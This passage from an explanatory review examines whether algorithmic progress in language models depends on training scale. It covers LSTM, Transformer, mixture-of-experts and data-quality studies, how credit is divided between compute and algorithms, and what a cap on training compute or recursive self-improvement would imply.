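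The result doesn't extend to all recurrent networks, the family of models that carry a running memory from token to token. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared Transformers with the xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can process a passage in parallel during training. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOPs for a single run. At every compute budget, the xLSTM reached a lower loss than the Transformer. The xLSTM needs less compute to combine information across a passage, and Beck and colleagues suggest that it does better because this leaves more compute for a larger model. Gundlach and colleagues left out LSTM designs from after 2018 because they wanted to measure historical progress. Their exponent of 0.067 therefore describes one old design and is weak evidence about recurrent networks in general.

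### Mixture-of-experts models

Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated how much the gain from mixture-of-experts models depends on scale. These models divide some of their layers into many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them, so they can have many more parameters without using more compute per token. The group assumed a 2× gain at every scale, based on earlier comparisons with ordinary, or dense, models.

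*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 300 models trained at the Chinese company Ant Group. The advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models grew as a power of compute, and it also grew as the fraction of experts in use fell. For a design that uses about 3% of its experts at a time, the researchers predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10^22 FLOPs. They then trained such a model with 0.85 billion active parameters, and it slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens. This test confirms the size of the gain at one scale, while the evidence that the gain grows comes from the smaller runs.

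Forethought cites this work, and another study that estimates 20× at 10^20 FLOPs, to argue that the 2025 paper understates scale dependence. A commenter on the group's announcement, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argues that older comparisons came out low because many researchers trained mixture-of-experts and dense models with the same number of tokens per active parameter, although mixture-of-experts models need several times more to perform best. After correcting for this, the commenter reads a January 2025 study as showing gains of 3× to 6×, depending on how many experts are active.

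Replacing 2× with 7× would raise the total for 2023 to about 12,000× and leave less than a factor of two unexplained, but it would also count a 2025 design toward the 2023 total. In the revised paper, Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer ways of scaling the number of experts may be scale-dependent, but say these fall outside the period studied. When a critic listed 15 untested innovations under *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a co-author of the paper similarly replied that it covers 2012 to early 2023 and that many of them came later.

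### Better training text

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Datasets are hard to compare by loss because a model's loss depends on the text used to test it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, scored models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. They combined training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOPs. At that budget, better data gave a gain of 12.0× and better recipes 3.7×.

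The recipes and data in this experiment all date from after the Transformer, so the results don't conflict with the LSTM comparison. They suggest that data mattered more than most of the small changes in the ablations. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, since adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. In terms of compute, however, the gains overlap considerably. Multiplying the two gains would give 44×, but the combined improvement was about 15× over six years, or 1.57× a year.

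The 12× can't simply fill the 6.5× gap in the reconstruction, because Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed collections of text. Careful filtering may help a model answer multiple-choice questions without making it much better at predicting those collections. Fogelson has said that the group does not claim data must account for the remainder. Ho attributes more of the overall progress to data, partly because models improved in the year before the Epoch AI article without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent algorithms cannot easily explain that improvement.

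Gains from data may also change with scale, possibly shrinking as training runs grow. Patel and Han think careful selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that filtering helps when compute is limited but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

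## Can progress still be split into a compute part and an algorithm part?

The standard method calculates total progress by multiplying the gain from compute by the gain from algorithms. If the gain from algorithms depends on compute, its size depends on whether an analyst counts it before or after the increase in compute.

The scaling laws fitted by Gundlach and colleagues provide an example. Suppose a developer starts with an LSTM that uses 10^18 FLOPs of training compute and ends with an older-recipe Transformer that uses 10^22. The fits give these reducible losses:

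| | 10^18 FLOPs | 10^22 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2.47 | 1.33 |
| Transformer | 1.87 | 0.83 |

If the developer switches from an LSTM to a Transformer before raising compute, an LSTM would need about 62 times as much compute to match the new model. If the developer switches after raising compute, an LSTM would need about 1,290 times as much. Both orders have the same starting point and end point, and the total improvement is about 13 million-fold, measured in LSTM compute.

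| Order | Credit to algorithm | Credit to compute | Algorithm's log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm first | 62× | about 210,000× | 25% |
| Compute first | 1,290× | 10,000× | 44% |

On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for at least 56% of the progress and the algorithm for at least 25%. The rest, a factor of about 21, appears only when both change, so it is due to both together. Averaging the two possible orders, compute first or algorithm first, gives the algorithm about 34%, but this is a convention for dividing credit, not a measurement.

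The switch lowers the loss slightly less at 10^22 FLOPs (by about 0.5) than at 10^18 (by 0.6), but it saves more compute at the larger scale because reducing the loss further takes so much compute there. The exact figures are uncertain, since the LSTM fit extends far beyond the group's largest LSTM run, but the order matters whenever the exponents differ.

### The choice of reference algorithm

The measured rate of progress also depends on the older algorithm chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that keep the same design and use more compute each year. The series becomes about 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over dense Transformers stays at 2×, so its rate of progress by that comparison is zero.

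The 63% rate comes from growth in compute. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1× a year, and the LSTM's disadvantage grows roughly as the 0.33 power of compute. Since 4.1^0.33 is about 1.6, the gain over LSTMs rises by about 60% a year without any new invention. Both rates are correct. The 63% is how quickly a developer who still used LSTMs would fall behind, and the zero is how much developers are improving on the methods they already have. However, the zero assumes that mixture-of-experts models have a constant advantage, which Tian and colleagues' results contradict.

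In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes applies this reasoning to the 2024 estimate. He imagines that labs switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute. If the Transformer's advantage grew tenfold by 2025, the standard method would measure another 10× of algorithmic progress, even though nobody had improved an algorithm. On this reading, the eight-month halving time mostly comes from counting the same switch repeatedly. Byrnes estimates that other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Chinchilla correction, probably total less than 10×.

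The amount of re-counting depends on the slope fitted in the 2024 study. If the fitted scaling law is too flat for Transformers, extra compute lowers their loss by more than the law predicts, and the study attributes the difference to the time trend rather than to compute. The low data exponent that Whitfill criticized suggests that the slope was too flat, but it doesn't establish how much of the trend this explains.

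Some progress continued after the switch to Transformers. Byrnes gives the example of nanochat, a small model that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. Both models are Transformers, so none of this reduction comes from that switch. As a rough guess, Byrnes attributes 6× to cheaper hardware, 5× to better learning algorithms, 2.5× to engineering for particular hardware and 8× to better data. The learning-algorithm and data factors multiply to 40×, or about 1.7× a year, which is well below the 2024 estimate.

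### What the "Secret Sauce" study found

Mertens and colleagues seem to reach a different conclusion about where algorithms matter. Their 809 models date from October 2022 to March 2025 and have scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. After correcting the scores for guessing, they fitted this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

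Predicting the log-odds of a score p, ln(p/(1 − p)), keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100%. The period term represents shared progress and rises by 0.69 between the first and last of three periods. A tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, so the rise in the period term has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

Mertens and colleagues obtained compute's 80–90% share of frontier performance from the best model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last, GPT-4.5. They also compared the first model to reach a modest score of 15%, Google's Flan-UL2, with the smallest later model from a major developer to do so, Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The equation divides the changes as follows:

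| Contribution to change in log-odds | Best model (30.2% to 84.6%) | Smallest model above 15% (16.6% to 18.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | about 0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute at the frontier rose nearly 5,000-fold, more than enough to explain the whole improvement. The compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold among major developers, or about 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Mertens and colleagues conclude that better methods matter most below the frontier, where they let developers build small, cheap models.

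The frontier result relies on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOPs for GPT-4.5. That is hard to reconcile with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which says the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOPs by early 2026. When Mertens and colleagues left out models whose compute estimates came from the same source as GPT-4.5's, DeepSeek V3 became the best late model. Compute then contributed 1.5 and shared progress 0.7, so compute was still the largest factor, but by a much smaller margin.

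### Do the two studies conflict?

Gundlach and colleagues find that algorithmic gains are larger in large training runs, whereas Mertens and colleagues find that algorithms matter most for small models. Most of the apparent conflict comes from what each comparison holds fixed. When the score stays the same and compute falls, better methods must account for all of the improvement. When compute grows 5,000-fold, that increase is far larger than a 7.5× gain from shared methods, even though the large model benefits from those methods as much as a small one does.

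The equation assumes scale-invariant progress, so it cannot show that algorithms help small models more. Mertens and colleagues looked for a relationship between developers' efficiency and model size. Developers of smaller models appeared more efficient, but the result was not statistically significant.

They also tested whether the slope had changed. It rose about 25%, from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the change (0.16) was smaller than its standard error (0.19), so it was not statistically significant. However, the older-recipe Transformer's exponent is only about a third larger than the LSTM's, and the test could easily have missed a change of that size.

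Separate regressions for small and large models from major developers give tentative evidence that algorithmic progress depends on scale. Their coefficients imply shared progress equivalent to multiplying compute by about 1.7 for the smaller models and 51 for the larger ones. But each regression covers only 61 models, and the smaller models' progress is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 51× estimate also depends on an unusually flat slope of score against compute among the larger models, which makes any improvement in score look like a large saving in compute.

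The studies differ in several other ways:

| | Gundlach and colleagues | Mertens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Loss on web text | Score on a multiple-choice test |
| Period | Methods from 2012 to 2023 | Models from late 2022 to early 2025 |
| Evidence | Small models trained for the study | Models built by many developers |
| Training after the main run | Excluded | Affects the scores |
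| Distillation | Absent | Counts as efficiency |

The most important difference is the period covered. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction both came before most of the models in the "Secret Sauce" data. Even if progress after 2022 were perfectly scale-invariant, that would not contradict the finding that earlier progress depended on scale.

Distillation also inflates the 50-fold reduction, because Nvidia made Minitron 4B by pruning a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. Both studies exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so they provide little evidence about one of the main sources of recent progress.

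The 2025 benchmark study by Ho and colleagues can't settle the question either, because it had too little data to test scale dependence. They estimated the slope of capability against compute at 0.18 for the first Llama family, 0.20 for the second and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, so the newest models gained least from extra compute. If exponents were steadily improving, the slope would rise with each family. Ho and colleagues could not explain the low Llama 3.1 figure and were suspicious of it.

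### What would happen if compute stopped growing?

Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, might substantially slow algorithmic progress. Their fits imply that if compute stops growing, the Transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM stops growing too, but this affects only progress measured against an old reference. The more important claim is that researchers would also find fewer new methods. A method that is transformative in a large run may look modest, or even harmful, in a small one, so researchers without large runs could overlook it.

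Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine whether AI systems could keep accelerating AI research without growth in compute or human labour. The usual model has capability equal to A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. As an extreme alternative, they consider

capability = min(A, T) × T

With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000, adds nothing, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. If progress works this way, automated research on fixed compute eventually stagnates.

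Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing, an effect economists call directed technical change. They had little reason to look for methods suited to fixed compute, and could not have tested methods that needed far more compute than they had. Under a lasting limit on compute, researchers or AI systems might instead find better ways to use small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

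The historical data can't distinguish between these explanations, since compute grew throughout. Some evidence comes from work deliberately done at a fixed, small scale. In the public competition to train a small model quickly, entrants have improved efficiency by about 1.6× a year, so progress continues without larger runs, though more slowly than most estimates for the field. AI agents given a similar task found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Neither case involves anything like the effort the leading labs would make if they could no longer increase their compute.

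Scale dependence also affects the paper's estimate of how close AI is to accelerating its own development. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%, and they put the recent figure at roughly 9%. They assume that multiplying algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as multiplying training compute by the same factor. If algorithms had only half that effect when compute was fixed, the threshold would rise from 15% to about 31%.

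### Limits on training runs and on research

Writing for Forethought in August 2026, Tillman considers a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOPs. Its drafters also want to restrict research on algorithms, partly because they expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold each year. Tillman argues that if most past algorithmic gains required larger runs, the cap would work better than the drafters thought, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

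Tillman's figures come from the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. With growing compute, algorithms became about 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025, doubling roughly every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOPs, the gain was 155×, a doubling every 13 months. The revised fits would give roughly 9,000× and 160×, a smaller but still large difference. Most of the fixed-compute gain comes from the switch to the Transformer.

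A cap at 10^24 FLOPs, however, would allow runs a million times larger than 10^18, so Tillman's fixed-compute rate can't be applied to it directly. Developers below the cap could also keep improving their data and the training they do after the main run. Some of the 50-fold reduction in the "Secret Sauce" study came from distilling larger models, and a cap that applied to everyone would eventually leave developers without larger models to learn from. The reduction therefore doesn't reliably show how quickly small models would improve under such a cap.

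Tillman thinks that holding back algorithms while compute keeps growing would work less well than previously thought. In the scenario *AI 2040*, training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOPs by 2035 while algorithmic progress slows. But larger runs make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice. Tillman suggests that if the Transformer had never been discovered, even a bad implementation today might beat an LSTM by 100× instead of 1,000×, which would still be hard to miss.

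Tillman thinks scale dependence could raise or lower the odds of a takeoff driven by software alone. Past progress at fixed compute was slower than researchers believed, which makes a takeoff less likely. But each increase in compute may also make new methods possible, so past progress is a weaker guide to what AI researchers might find at 10^32 FLOPs. Tillman's broader conclusions also depend on whether reinforcement learning and other training after the main run benefit from scale. Tillman thinks they probably do, but nobody has measured this as cleanly as the effect of scale on loss.

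### Can small developers still catch up?

Before the 2025 experiments, the group had argued that small developers would eventually catch up with the leaders. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer that spends $1,000 on every model with a leader whose spending grows about 3.6× a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4× a year and algorithms that improve 2.8× a year. The leader's loss falls faster at first, but the decline slows as it approaches the irreducible loss, while the small developer keeps improving and closes the gap.

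With a scaling exponent of 0.155, the gap peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks. Among real models in a fixed price range, the gap to the best score on MMLU-Pro narrowed considerably. But when the researchers compared models by number of parameters, the gap appeared constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

In this argument, both developers get the same algorithmic gain, but the group's later experiments call that into question. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOPs, algorithms may have contributed only about 20× over roughly a decade, less than the 32× they attribute to hardware over ten years. They conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with more compute.

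Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, reply that scale dependence does not change the long-run result, because it has the same effect as faster growth in the leader's spending, and the original argument already allows for any constant rate of growth. On a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, the small developer still catches up as long as its effective compute keeps growing exponentially. On a measure without a limit, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, the leader may stay ahead permanently, with or without scale dependence.

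But the long run could be much further away. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the group's experiments as showing algorithmic gains of about 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier. With those rates in the original model, the gap peaks at 4.4 years instead of 3.3 and is nearly 80% wider at its peak. Once the leader is close to the irreducible loss, the remaining gap halves about every six years instead of every three.
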